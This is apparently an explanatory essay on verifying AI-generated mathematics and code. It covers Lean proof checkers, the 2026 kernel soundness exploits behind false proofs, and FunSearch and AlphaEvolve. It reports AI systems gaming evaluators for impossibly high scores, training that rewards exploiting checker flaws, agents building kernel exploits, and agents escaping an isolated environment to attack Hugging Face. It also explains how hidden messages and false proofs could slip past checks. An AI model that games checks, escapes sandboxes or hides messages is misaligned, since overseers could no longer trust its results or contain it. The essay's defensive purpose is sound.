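axiom shortcut : 2 + 2 = 5

theorem two_is_square : Square 2 := trivial
theorem bad_sum : 2 + 2 = 5 := shortcut
```

The first line runs a command while Lean compiles the file. Here the command only prints a message, but it could also read or delete files. The next two lines change what "square" means and assume a false equation, and the "theorems" follow immediately. All of this uses ordinary features of Lean, so a checker has to catch it even if Lean has no bugs.

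Because compiling can run code, it has to happen somewhere the code cannot escape from. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe how they did this for Epoch AI's benchmark of 68 open conjectures. They used two containers, which are sealed environments on a computer, with no network access. The AI works in one container, where it can run any command. It could tamper with its own copy of Lean, but that wouldn't help it because only the text of its proof leaves the container. The other container has a clean copy of Lean, which compiles the proof in a sandbox that can write to very few places. A program outside the sandbox decides whether the proof passes.

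The checker then compares the theorem's statement with a trusted copy that people have reviewed. Every definition that the statement uses, directly or through other definitions, must also match the trusted copy, because `two_is_square : Square 2` looks the same even if somebody has changed the meaning of `Square`.

Lean tracks the axioms each theorem depends on, and `#print axioms bad_sum` would list `shortcut`. Checkers usually permit only Lean's three standard axioms. Roughly, under these axioms, equivalent propositions are equal, related objects become equal when grouped into classes, and one can pick an element from any nonempty collection. Rejecting all other axioms also rules out `sorry` and `native_decide`, a tactic that runs a compiled program and accepts its answer without checking it, because each introduces an additional axiom.

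A compiled Lean file can contain theorems that the kernel never checked, because Lean has an option to skip the kernel and lets programs add theorems directly. The checker therefore replays the proof by sending every declaration through a fresh kernel. Exporting the declarations as plain data first is safest, because the process that decides the verdict then never has to load code that the generator wrote.

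A replay doesn't help if the kernel has a bug, so the next step is to run a second kernel written by different programmers. If one kernel accepts a proof and the other rejects it, at least one has a bug. In slides from June, Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit that develops Lean, lists several kernels besides its own C++ one: nanoda and nanobruijn, both written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean itself. Anyone can submit another kernel to a public "arena".

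Proof checking needs limits on time and memory, because a tiny proof can require enormous amounts of both. The number `2^100000000000` takes 14 characters to write and 12.5 gigabytes to store in binary. According to Lean FRO's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), the kernel now has a default limit of 128 megabytes on the natural numbers it computes. If a proof exceeds a limit, the checker should return 0. This may cause it to reject a valid proof, but not to accept a false one. The checker should return its verdict at a fixed time, as with any other answer.

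### What Comparator, SafeVerify and AXLE check

Few users will want to assemble these steps themselves. Lean FRO maintains a tool, Comparator, that compiles the file in a sandbox, compares the statement and its definitions with the trusted copy, checks the axioms and replays the proof. Users can add nanoda as a second kernel.

SafeVerify is an older, independent tool that does the comparison, the axiom check and the replay. It works on compiled files, so its users have to set up isolated compiling themselves. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) used separate containers for the AI, compiling and SafeVerify.

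AXLE, a cloud service from Axiom, has a tool called `verify_proof` that runs each request in a separate sandbox without network access (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026, *AXLE*). The tool checks the theorem against the trusted statement and rejects `sorry`, extra axioms and code that Lean marks as unsafe. But it doesn't replay the proof, so it can accept an unchecked theorem if a program in the file adds it directly. Xin and colleagues chose not to replay proofs because training a prover can involve thousands of checks at once.

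| | Comparator | SafeVerify | AXLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiles in a sandbox | yes | no | yes |
| Compares the theorem with a trusted copy | yes | yes | yes |
| Limits the axioms | yes | yes | yes |
| Replays every declaration | yes | yes | no |
| Median time per proof | 95.7 seconds | 10.1 seconds | 0.97 seconds |

Xin and colleagues measured these times on 1,000 requests from AXLE's normal traffic. Comparator failed to finish 62 within ten minutes and gave the same verdict as AXLE on the other 938. SafeVerify rejected seven proofs that the other two accepted, because it mishandled the names that Lean gives to private lemmas.

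The perfect agreement between AXLE and Comparator is weaker evidence than it looks, because both rejected 880 of the 938 and accepted only 58. With so few acceptances, Comparator might still reject up to about 5% of the proofs that AXLE accepts in such traffic (at 95% confidence). Agreement on normal traffic is also little evidence of agreement on hostile files. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that someone could craft a proof that AXLE would wrongly accept but the slower tools would reject, and they recommend those tools for untrusted code from outside. Someone who also needs speed could run AXLE first and then run Comparator only on the proofs AXLE accepts, which were about 6% of this sample.

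Adamczewski compared SafeVerify and Comparator on a harder set of problems. OEIS Open consists of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which an AI translated into Lean. SafeVerify accepted Claude Opus 4.8's proofs or disproofs of 147 conjectures, and Comparator accepted 144 from the same submissions. Comparator rejected the submissions for five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect, and accepted two proofs on which SafeVerify had run out of resources.

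Neither difference suggests that the model tried to cheat. But both tools replay proofs through Lean's own kernel, so the recheck is evidence only about the software around the kernel. A proof that exploited a bug in the kernel itself could have passed both.

Adamczewski and Bloom used Comparator from the start for FrontierMath Erdős. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% (two of the 68 conjectures), and four other models scored 0%. Adamczewski and Bloom call an accepted proof definitive, unlike the numerical evidence that some other benchmarks accept. They say they still have to trust Comparator, its sandbox and the Lean kernel.

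### The false proofs of 2026

Trust in the kernel became harder to justify over the year. In *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, posted on 4 January, Hanson (2026) gave a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that passed both SafeVerify and lean4checker, the tool SafeVerify was adapted from.

More reports followed in quick succession in July. According to Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, and the fix came out on 22 July. An attacker could exploit the bug only by running code in the same process as the kernel, and such an attacker already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. Comparator's users were safe because it keeps the generator's code out of that process.

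Three days later Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Kumar's file had no gaps marked `sorry`, and Lean accepted it because it exploited a missing check in the kernel.

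On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later, according to de Moura's postmortem of 1 August, which skybrian quotes in the discussion-site post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The new release, Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), came out the same day as the fix and warned that the bug also worked against Comparator.

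A second kernel, nanoda, should have caught the error, but an unrelated bug let the false disproof through. Jeremy Chen had already reported that bug, and a fix had been available for a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner of Lean FRO suggested another explanation, that models had recently become strong enough to find such bugs. If a generator can read bug reports, every published report helps it attack users who haven't updated yet.

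VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* lists the Collatz bug as a medium-severity security vulnerability, scoring it 6.8 out of 10. The bug is more serious than that for someone who keeps only the verdict, because they have nothing else to rely on.

Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), released on 10 August, includes twelve kernel changes. Two of them fixed soundness bugs, the Collatz bug and a new one, that affected Comparator users who didn't also run an external kernel such as nanoda.

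A month later the security company Trail of Bits got Lean 4.33.1 to display blue ticks beside an absurd "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces the bug to a function outside the kernel that cuts pieces out of text. The company found the bug while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. The bug is a good reason not to treat the ticks in an editor as a check.

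Lean 4.34.0, released on 14 September, fixed three more ways to prove a contradiction. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three after testing Lean with the company's internal models. The first was a faulty cache that made the kernel's results depend on its earlier computations, and an OpenAI agent built two exploits from it. The second was another missing check. The third was a memory error in the runtime, the code that supports compiled Lean programs while they run. Lean FRO notes that none of the three endangers people who only compile their own code.

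The alternative kernels would have helped with most of these bugs, but no single one is known to have been safe from all of them:

| False proof | Lean's kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collatz "disproof" | accepted | old version accepted | has the same bug |
| Faulty cache | accepted | rejected | not reported |
| Second missing check | accepted | accepted | probably safe |
| Memory error | accepted, given 18 GB of free memory | unaffected | runs on the same runtime |

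An up-to-date nanoda would have caught three of the four, and lean4lean would probably have caught the other. Users who required both checkers to agree with Lean's own kernel would probably have accepted none of these proofs. Users whose only second kernel was an old copy of nanoda could have accepted two.

Later releases can also call old verdicts into question. A user who had accepted an untrusted proof on 1 July after checking it only with Comparator would have had reason to check it again after the releases of 28 July, 10 August and 14 September. Rechecking is easy, but only if the user has kept the proof object.

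The risk from a possible bug in the checker also depends on the statement being proved. Suppose there is one chance in 10,000 that a generator can really disprove the Collatz conjecture, and one in 1,000 that it can fool the checker. If it submits whatever it has, an accepted proof is false about 10 times out of 11. Now suppose the statement is a routine lemma that the generator can prove 90% of the time, and it tries to fool the checker only when it can't. With the same chance of an exploit, only about one accepted proof in 9,000 is false. An accepted proof therefore deserves much less trust when the result would be astonishing.

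### Which defence stops which failure

Each step of the procedure helps mainly against one of the two failures.

| Defence | Against a wrong verdict | Against a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated compiling | stops the file's code from changing the verdict | confines the code |
| Trusted copy of the statement | catches changed theorems and definitions | no help |
| List of permitted axioms | catches added assumptions | no help |
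| Replay in a fresh kernel | catches unchecked theorems, but not kernel bugs | no help |
| Second kernel | catches bugs that the kernels don't share | no help |
| Limits on time and memory | only by luck | stop a proof from paralysing the machine |
| One-bit exit with fixed timing | no help | limits what gets out |
| New machine for each check | protects later verdicts | removes anything the code left behind |

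A second kernel can make a breach slightly more likely because it is one more program that reads hostile data, so it should run in its own container. The log is another weak point, because the `#eval` line in the example above can print any text and people often read the log to find out why a proof failed. If the generator isn't trusted, they should delete the log or treat it as part of the retained output.

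The memory error that Selsam reported shows that one bug could in principle cause both failures. His exploit produced a false proof, but attackers often use memory errors to run their own code. Both the replay and the compilation therefore need isolation, even though the kernel reads only data. In FrontierMath Erdős, the container around Comparator provides this. A memory limit of 16 gigabytes would also have stopped this exploit, which needed at least 18, though nobody could have chosen the limit for that reason beforehand. Runtime bugs can affect programs as well as proofs. *Who Watches the Watchers* describes a bug in the runtime beneath a compression program that AI agents had proved correct.

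### Are the kernels becoming more reliable?

There is a good case that they are. A kernel is small compared with most software, and programmers can fix each bug permanently. Lean's developers fixed the Collatz bug within an hour of the report and then looked for related problems. The August and September releases added checks beyond those needed to block known exploits. For example, the kernel now checks some of the rules it generates, so a future mistake in generating them is less likely to go unnoticed. AI has also helped the defenders. Hulin, Trail of Bits and Selsam all used it to find bugs, which they then reported.

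Better ways to check proofs may follow. Volunteers are working on a proof that lean4lean is correct, and Breitner is developing lean-inductive-models, which translates some of Lean's most complicated definitions into simpler ones that are easier to check. The tool already catches both exploits of the faulty cache. Kumar's company uses Candle, a checker that comes with a proof of its correctness, although it works in a different logic from Lean's.

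Between 28 July and 14 September, Lean FRO released fixes for five soundness bugs that mattered to people who check untrusted proofs, about one every ten days. The rate may fall as the bugs run out, but it also depends on how many people are looking for them and how good their models are. A month without new bugs would be reassuring only if people had kept searching as hard. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too, and its author would not be surprised by a new one tomorrow.

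The kernels are also not fully independent of one another. lean4lean has the Collatz bug because it copies that part of its design from Lean's kernel, and the same kind of definition is one of the last parts still to be formalized for its correctness proof. nanoda is a separate program written in a different language, but it accepted the same bad proof as Lean's kernel in September. All the kernels also depend on other software. Lean 4.34.0 requires a newer version of GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic with large numbers, because bugs in older versions can make Lean accept false results in rare cases.

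Training can also teach a model to exploit flaws in the checker, because developers reward the model whenever the checker accepts its proof, whether or not the proof is valid. AXLE has served more than 500 million requests of all kinds. If a flaw let through one invalid proof in every ten million checks, a training run with 500 million checks would reward 50 invalid proofs, and the model would learn to produce more of them. Developers who use a fast checker without a replay leave such flaws open to exploitation during training. They could reduce the risk by rechecking a sample of accepted proofs with Comparator and a second kernel, and stopping the run if any fail.

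In September two formal methods specialists bet $256 on whether this will soon cause real confusion. One wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result that passes Comparator but is flawed, and the flaw survives at least 48 hours of discussion that includes two or more experienced Lean programmers. A bug in Lean would count, as would a subtly wrong statement, which the people who review statements are responsible for catching.

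The one betting that it will happen expects training to produce models that cheat, and some of them to get past a quick review by experts. The other also expects more soundness bugs and more AI systems that exploit them, but thinks the experts will notice in time. Exploits usually need unusual commands that are easy to search for, and they tend to break when someone checks them in a different way. For instance, the bad definition in the Collatz file produces an error when someone writes it out as ordinary Lean code. Everyone who reviewed that file noticed the cheat, and so did Claude.

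The second bettor's argument is persuasive for proofs that experts examine. It is less persuasive for someone who checks a thousand routine lemmas overnight and deletes the proofs, because nobody will examine those proofs in any other way. Such users rely on the checker alone, so they have the strongest reason to run several kernels and keep the proofs.

Even a proof of a famous result can be too long for experts to read. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and published about 17 million lines of Lean code. Reading them at one line per second would take more than six months without a break, though experts can use software to search for suspicious definitions. On 21 November, Lean FRO said it had run the code through Lean's checker and had "full confidence" in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians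 must rely on machines to check new results*. The article argues that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. But two of the four false proofs in the table above relied on bugs that Lean's kernel shared with another kernel. Agreement between several kernels is still much better evidence than acceptance by one.

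## Running a generated program to obtain a checkable result

Ordinary code, such as the cap set scoring function, can check some mathematical results directly, without a proof assistant. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve have a language model write programs that look for such results. Someone has to run this untrusted code, but can often delete it once it has produced its result.

### What the model writes

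Google DeepMind (2023) described FunSearch as the first use of language models to make discoveries on open problems in the mathematical sciences. In the cap set experiments, people wrote most of the program, and the model wrote only the function that gives each vector a priority. For eight dimensions, the program lists all 6,561 possible vectors, sorts them by priority, and adds each one in turn unless it completes a forbidden triple with two vectors already in the set. The resulting set therefore never contains a forbidden triple, and a bad priority function only makes the set smaller.

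The search starts from a function that gives every vector priority 0. For each new attempt, FunSearch prompts the model with two earlier functions, the better one last, to generate the next version. Romera-Paredes and colleagues kept the stored functions on separate "islands" so that one early success could not displace every other approach. Periodically, they emptied the worse half of the islands and restarted each with one of the best functions from the others. Within an island, FunSearch is more likely to select functions that are short and high-scoring. With around a million samples from the model, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. In three to seven dimensions, it only matched the known records.

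AlphaEvolve gives the model more freedom than FunSearch, which evolved 10 to 20 lines of Python. Users mark the parts of a program that the model may change, and the model replies with edits, each a passage to find and its replacement. These edits can add up to hundreds of lines in any programming language. AlphaEvolve can run new programs on easy tests first, and on harder ones only if they do well. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies it to encrypted computation on Google's chips, only the top-ranked correct programs go back into the database.

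Users can also ask a language model to grade qualities that are hard to measure, such as simplicity. This weakens the check, because a program could include comments written to influence the grader.

### From a program to 512 points

The priority function that led to the record has some odd rules, such as multiplying a vector's priority by 1.5 if it contains no zeros and its second entry equals its last. Users don't have to understand why this works to use the cap set. They can run the program on an isolated machine and have it write 512 lines of eight digits. A trusted program on another machine rejects the file if it has any other format, then checks all 130,816 pairs of vectors and sorts the lines. The users can then delete the generated program and wipe the machine that ran it.

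Sorting removes more than half of what the list could carry. Each vector is one of 3⁸ = 6,561, which takes about 12.68 bits, so 512 vectors in any order can carry

512 × log₂ 6,561 ≈ 6,490 bits.

If the lines must be different and in order, the list is one of the possible sets of 512 vectors, and it can carry only

log₂ C(6,561, 512) ≈ 2,590 bits,

where C(6,561, 512) is the number of ways to choose 512 vectors from 6,561. Fixing the order has removed about 3,900 bits of free choice.

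The real figure is lower still, because most sets of 512 vectors break the rule. But a generator that has found one valid set can easily make others. Three digits sum to zero modulo 3 exactly when they are all equal or all different, so swapping the labels 0, 1 and 2 within a coordinate or reordering the coordinates keeps the set valid. There are 8! × 6⁸ such changes, about 68 billion, and the choice among them can carry up to 36 bits. A trusted program could go through all these versions and keep the first in alphabetical order as the canonical form. More general changes of coordinates can carry up to about 113 bits, and they produce far too many versions to try one by one.

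| What the user keeps | Most it can carry |
|---|---|
| The 512 points in the generator's order | about 6,490 bits |
| The priority function, about 540 characters | about 3,560 bits |
| The 512 points in sorted order | about 2,590 bits |
| The size of the set, from 0 to 512 | about 9 bits |
| The answer to "are 512 points possible?" | 1 bit |

Users who only want the answer to that question can delete the vectors too, but then nobody can repeat the check. A set of 512 vectors doesn't rule out a set of 513, and mathematicians know the exact maximum only for up to six dimensions.

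### Are short programs easier to understand?

Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that for structured problems a program is more concise than a list of the solution's parts, and tends to be easier to interpret. The cap set record only partly supports the claim about size. The priority function takes about 540 characters without indentation, and at 6.6 bits per character it can carry about 3,560 bits. That is much less than the unsorted list takes, but more than the sorted one. This figure does not count the code people wrote that the function depends on.

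The claim is much stronger for larger objects. FunSearch also looked for admissible sets, which show how to combine small cap sets into large ones. One of these sets has 237,984 vectors, each with 24 entries, of which 17 are nonzero. Storing this set takes about 4.4 million bits, even in a compact format. A 1,000-character program can carry about 6,600 bits, less than a six-hundredth as much.

A program that produces a checkable result may still be hard to understand. The researchers noticed that the function for the record cap set compares entries in mirrored positions, and they used this to write their own description of the set as four groups of 128 vectors. Their version is about three times as long as the generated function but easier to follow, because it directly specifies which vectors belong to the set.

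In another case, reading the code led to a better result. A function for a smaller admissible set treated its twelve coordinates as four groups of three. The researchers confirmed that the set had a matching symmetry and searched only for symmetric sets. The size of the largest cap sets grows roughly like Cⁿ with the dimension n, and this search raised the proven lower bound on C from 2.2184 to 2.2202. The known upper bound is 2.756. These examples show that people can learn from such programs, but Romera-Paredes and colleagues did not compare how well readers understood programs and lists. The example is reassuring about retained output because the researchers took one idea from the code and could test it without trusting its source.

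Some good solutions may have no short description. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for a function whose convolution with itself is as close as possible to a flat block. Convolution here combines the function with a shifted mirror image of itself. The best function found improved the known bound from about 0.90 to 0.961. It has 50,000 steps and is so irregular that it is hard to plot. Storing the height of each step in 64 bits takes 3.2 million bits in total. A witness can therefore be much larger than the program that found it, and users who need only the bound should keep only the bound.

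### 48 multiplications and 4,096 equations

The usual way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. In 2025, AlphaEvolve found a method for matrices of complex numbers that takes 48. Novikov and colleagues describe this as the first improvement in 56 years for methods that also work when the entries are themselves matrices. Such methods can be applied repeatedly to multiply large matrices. An earlier method with 47 multiplications works only in arithmetic with two numbers, 0 and 1.

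The 48-multiplication method came from running a program that the model had modified. Novikov and colleagues started with a standard program that gradually adjusts a table of numbers until it describes a valid method, and AlphaEvolve improved that program through 15 rounds of changes. They scored each version by the smallest number of multiplications it achieved and by how many of its random starting points reached that number. The table is the witness, so users don't need the program once they have the table.

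In a method of this kind, each of the 48 products is a weighted sum of the first matrix's 16 entries multiplied by a weighted sum of the second matrix's 16 entries. Each of the 16 entries of the result is a weighted sum of the 48 products. Each product therefore needs 16 + 16 + 16 = 48 coefficients, which makes 48 × 48 = 2,304 in total.

To check them, take any entry a of the first matrix, b of the second and c of the result. If u, v and w are the coefficients that belong to these entries in product r, then

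u₁v₁w₁ + u₂v₂w₂ + … + u₄₈v₄₈w₄₈

must equal 1 if a × b is one of the terms of c, and 0 otherwise. The top-left entry of the result, for instance, is a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁ + a₁₃b₃₁ + a₁₄b₄₁. For this entry, the sum must be 1 for the pair a₁₂ and b₂₁, but 0 for a₁₂ and b₃₁. There are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 such equations, and a short program can check them all:

```python
from itertools import product

def is_valid(U, V, W):       # 48 rows of 16 coefficients each
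    cells = list(product(range(4), repeat=2))
    for a, b, c in product(range(16), repeat=3):
        (i, j), (k, l) = cells[a], cells[b]
        wanted = 1 if j == k and cells[c] == (i, l) else 0
        total = sum(u[a] * v[b] * w[c] for u, v, w in zip(U, V, W))
        if total != wanted:
            return False
    return len(U) == len(V) == len(W) == 48
```

If all the equations hold, the method gives the right answer for every pair of 4-by-4 matrices. Passing tests on a million random matrices would not guarantee this.

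The equations have to hold exactly, but the search works with approximate decimals. Novikov and colleagues therefore rounded every coefficient to the nearest integer or half-integer, which computers can store exactly, before checking. Rounding also leaves less room for a hidden message. Before rounding, the 2,304 complex coefficients take 294,912 bits in the usual format, and a generator could hide a message in their last digits. If the real and imaginary parts all lie between −1 and 1 after rounding, each coefficient has only 25 possible values, and the table can carry at most about 10,700 bits. Up to 203 of these bits can come from the order of the 48 products, unless the checker sorts them.

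Rounding doesn't work for every problem. AlphaEvolve also found 593 spheres in 11 dimensions that all touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping, one more than the previous record. It produced decimal coordinates that left tiny overlaps between the spheres. Georgiev and colleagues used a mathematical argument to show that an approximate solution with small enough errors can be turned into an exact one. That argument is then part of the trusted base.

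Three later papers improved the 48-multiplication method without changing the number of multiplications. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) eliminated the complex numbers. It did the same for AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 3-by-4 and 4-by-7 matrices, using a change of coordinates that requires only the published coefficients, not the program that found them. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) gave a version with smaller numerical errors. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gave one that needs only 204 other operations, such as additions, and works in any number system where one can divide by 2.

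The 2026 work on recursive algorithms doesn't claim that its method is optimal or faster in practice. Applied at six levels to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, the method takes about 12% fewer multiplications than one that uses 49 multiplications per level, but additions and moving data also take time. The 4,096 equations prove that the method is correct and show how many multiplications it needs. Users have to measure its speed on their own computers.

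### Results that have only a score

In bin packing, users may need the program itself. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and the program must put each into a bin before it sees the next. On simulated loads of 100,000 items, FunSearch's program used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% for the common rule of choosing the fullest bin in which the item fits. Once a load is packed, the packing is a witness, because anyone can confirm that no bin is overfull and count the bins. But users want the program to pack future items well, and their only evidence that it will is its score on other loads.

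Sometimes a program produces an object to check, but the check gives only an estimate. One of Georgiev and colleagues' geometry problems is to arrange slanted prisms so that together they fill as little space as possible. The evaluator estimated the volume by testing random points. Suppose an arrangement fills 0.1 of a box and the evaluator tests a million points. The estimate will typically be off by about 0.0003. If a search tries 10,000 arrangements with exactly this volume, the one with the lowest estimate will appear to fill only about 0.0988 of the box. Users can remove this bias by scoring the winner again on new random points. Calculating the volume exactly would be better, because the arrangement would then be a proper witness.

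A claim about infinitely many cases needs a proof. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for programs that build small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in grids where the coordinates wrap around after a prime number p. They scored each program on many large primes. In three dimensions, one program used

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5 that is 53 of the 125 points in the grid, and a computer can check those 53 points directly. But checking more primes would never cover them all.

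The researchers therefore gave the program to Deep Think, a Google DeepMind reasoning system, which worked out the formula and a proof. AlphaProof then translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof. The proof also gave no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes, so the researchers had to check it by hand.

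### Programs that exploit the scoring function

For the first problem in their project, Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself, relative to its total size. AlphaEvolve could submit any function, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. In every attempt, AlphaEvolve eventually found a highly irregular function that exploited errors in these estimates and received an impossibly high score.

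For example, sin²(10πx) averages one half between 0 and 1, but it is zero at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. An evaluator that checked only those points would treat the function as zero everywhere. If calculating the score involves dividing by the function's total size, the generator could use such a function to make the score arbitrarily high.

The exploit was easy to notice because mathematicians had already proved that no function can score above 0.411. The best known function scored about 0.37, so a false score of 0.38 would have looked like a discovery. For problems without a proven limit, even a very high score might look genuine.

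Georgiev and colleagues say they would allow only bounded step functions with fixed-width steps if they tried the problem again. A program can calculate the integrals of such functions exactly by adding up the steps, so there are no estimates to exploit. They used this format for several related problems and improved the earlier bounds, but did not report a new attempt at the original problem.

They also saw exploits when the evaluator checked a condition at only some points when it had to hold everywhere, and when it relied on answers from cheap language models. For a problem about functions that must stay positive beyond a certain point, they compared a fast evaluator using ordinary decimals with a slower one using exact fractions. Users can run the fast one during the search and the exact one on the best results. This keeps false results out of the final list, but the search may still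 waste most of its time on candidates that only the fast evaluator accepts.

Setting up a good evaluator can take much longer than writing its code. Georgiev and colleagues needed at most a few hours to prepare an average problem, probably because they mostly chose problems that mathematicians had already stated precisely. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Scientists often discover what they should have asked for only when they see the first results.

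If someone finds a flaw in the evaluator a year later, users can recheck a stored witness, just as they can an archived proof. But if the output was a bin-packing program, the company may already have used it for a year.

### The program runs before the check

Unlike a proof object, a generated program is checked by compiling and running it, as Kang and Kim point out. Deleting the program afterwards does not undo what it did while running, and even rejected programs have run. If each of a million candidates had a one in ten million chance of breaking out of its test environment, the chance of at least one breakout would be nearly 10%. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of candidates, but each can be hundreds of lines long and take 100 hours of computing time to test.

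In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Users therefore need to isolate the machine before they run the first candidate program, even if they plan to check the result carefully.

Researchers can also restrict what the candidate programs can do. The priority function behind the 512-point cap set uses only arithmetic, comparisons and a loop over the eight entries of a vector. The researchers could have had the model write it in a small language that has only those operations and therefore no commands for files or networks. A program in that language could still give bad priorities, but it could not do anything outside the calculation unless the interpreter had a bug. The search program for matrix multiplication is harder to restrict because it depends on large numerical libraries, so its users have to rely more on isolating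 the machine that runs it.

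## Putting a generated program into use

A scheduler is useful only while it runs, so its users have to keep the whole program after the check and let it act on inputs that nobody tested. Even so, several generated programs are in production, and their developers have described how they tested them.

### A scheduling formula for Google's data centres

Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, can leave capacity stranded. If jobs have taken all of a machine's memory but only half of its processors, the other half sits idle. Novikov and colleagues used an early version of AlphaEvolve to improve the rule that ranks machines for each new job. The rule they published is

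score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m),

where c is the fraction of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the same fraction for memory. Borg picks the machine with the highest score, though it also weighs other objectives.

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. On a machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free, c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. On a machine with 16 processors and 16 gigabytes free, c is 0.125, m is 0.5 and the score is about −4.9. The job goes to the first machine because its score is higher. Placing the job on the second machine would have left 14 processors free with only 8 gigabytes of memory.

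The search started from the rule Google was already using. A simulator scored each candidate on historical records of jobs and machines, and the developers then tested the new rule on recent records the search had not used. It did better than the old rule, so they introduced it across all of Google's data centres. Measurements after the rollout showed that it recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. By May 2025 it had been in production for over a year, according to Novikov and colleagues. The 0.7% figure is Google's own, and the company's update a year later did not give a new one.

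The rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, so Novikov and colleagues call its decisions "effectively correct by construction". A bad rule could waste capacity, but it couldn't put a job on a machine that is too small.

Unusual inputs can still cause trouble. As printed, the formula divides by zero if a job requests no processor capacity or no memory. In some programming languages the program would stop with an error, and in others it would give every machine a score of minus infinity, which makes the ranking useless. Google's full code may well handle such jobs separately. If it doesn't, a simulator that replays old records will reveal the problem only if the records include such a job.

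### Code for AI chips

To multiply large matrices, a chip splits them into smaller blocks, and the best block size depends on the shape of the matrices. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for choosing the size. Novikov and colleagues collected shapes from real users, used half of them in the search and kept the other half for testing. The rule made the operation 23% faster on average and shortened the training of Google's Gemini models by 1%. It decides only how to divide the work, so a poor choice slows the multiplication but doesn't make the result wrong.

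AlphaEvolve also rewrote part of FlashAttention, a routine that many language models use, and made it 32% faster. A mistake in this code could change the routine's output. The developers compared every version with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. Novikov and colleagues don't describe how the experts established this.

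AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for Google's AI chips. The chip's designers checked the change, and software used later in the design process independently found the same improvement. Google has to check a circuit before making the chips because it can't replace the circuit afterward, whereas it can replace a scheduling rule within hours if the rule causes problems.

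In May 2026 Novikov and colleagues described AlphaEvolve as a core component of Google's infrastructure. It had become a regular tool for designing chips, and in two days it had found better rules for managing caches, work that had previously taken people months. It had also reduced unnecessary writing to storage in Google's Spanner database by 20%. They didn't say in the announcement who reviewed any of this code.

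AlphaEvolve became generally available to Google's cloud customers in July, according to InfoQ (2026). Google Cloud recommends four steps to them, the last of which is to deploy the optimised program directly into production. None of the four is a separate review. At least one user, the software company JetBrains, does add a review, and told Google that engineers "still own the benchmark, review, and release decision".

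### AlphaDev's sorting routines

An older example shows what a thorough review can look like. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, a system trained to write short sorting routines one processor instruction at a time. Its routine for three numbers has 17 instructions instead of 18, and its routine for five has 42 instead of 46.

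The researchers tested these routines on every possible ordering of the inputs. This is feasible because the behavior of a routine that only compares and moves numbers depends only on their order. Five numbers have only 541 possible orderings, counting ties. A scheduler that does arithmetic with its inputs has no such short list of cases to test.

One of AlphaDev's savings depends on an assumption. Suppose an earlier step has already put B and C in order, so that B is at most C. The smallest of A, B and C is then min(A, B), and the routine can skip the comparison with C. The full step returns

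min(A, B), max(min(A, C), B), max(A, C).

The step correctly turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3. But if someone reuses it where B and C may be out of order, it can turn 3, 2, 1 into 2, 2, 3. A test that checked only whether the output was in order would accept this result, even though the 1 has disappeared.

The developers rewrote AlphaDev's instructions in C++ before proposing the routines for the standard library of LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler project. Mankowitz and colleagues report that the new versions were up to 70% faster for sequences of five numbers and about 1.7% faster for sequences of more than 250,000.

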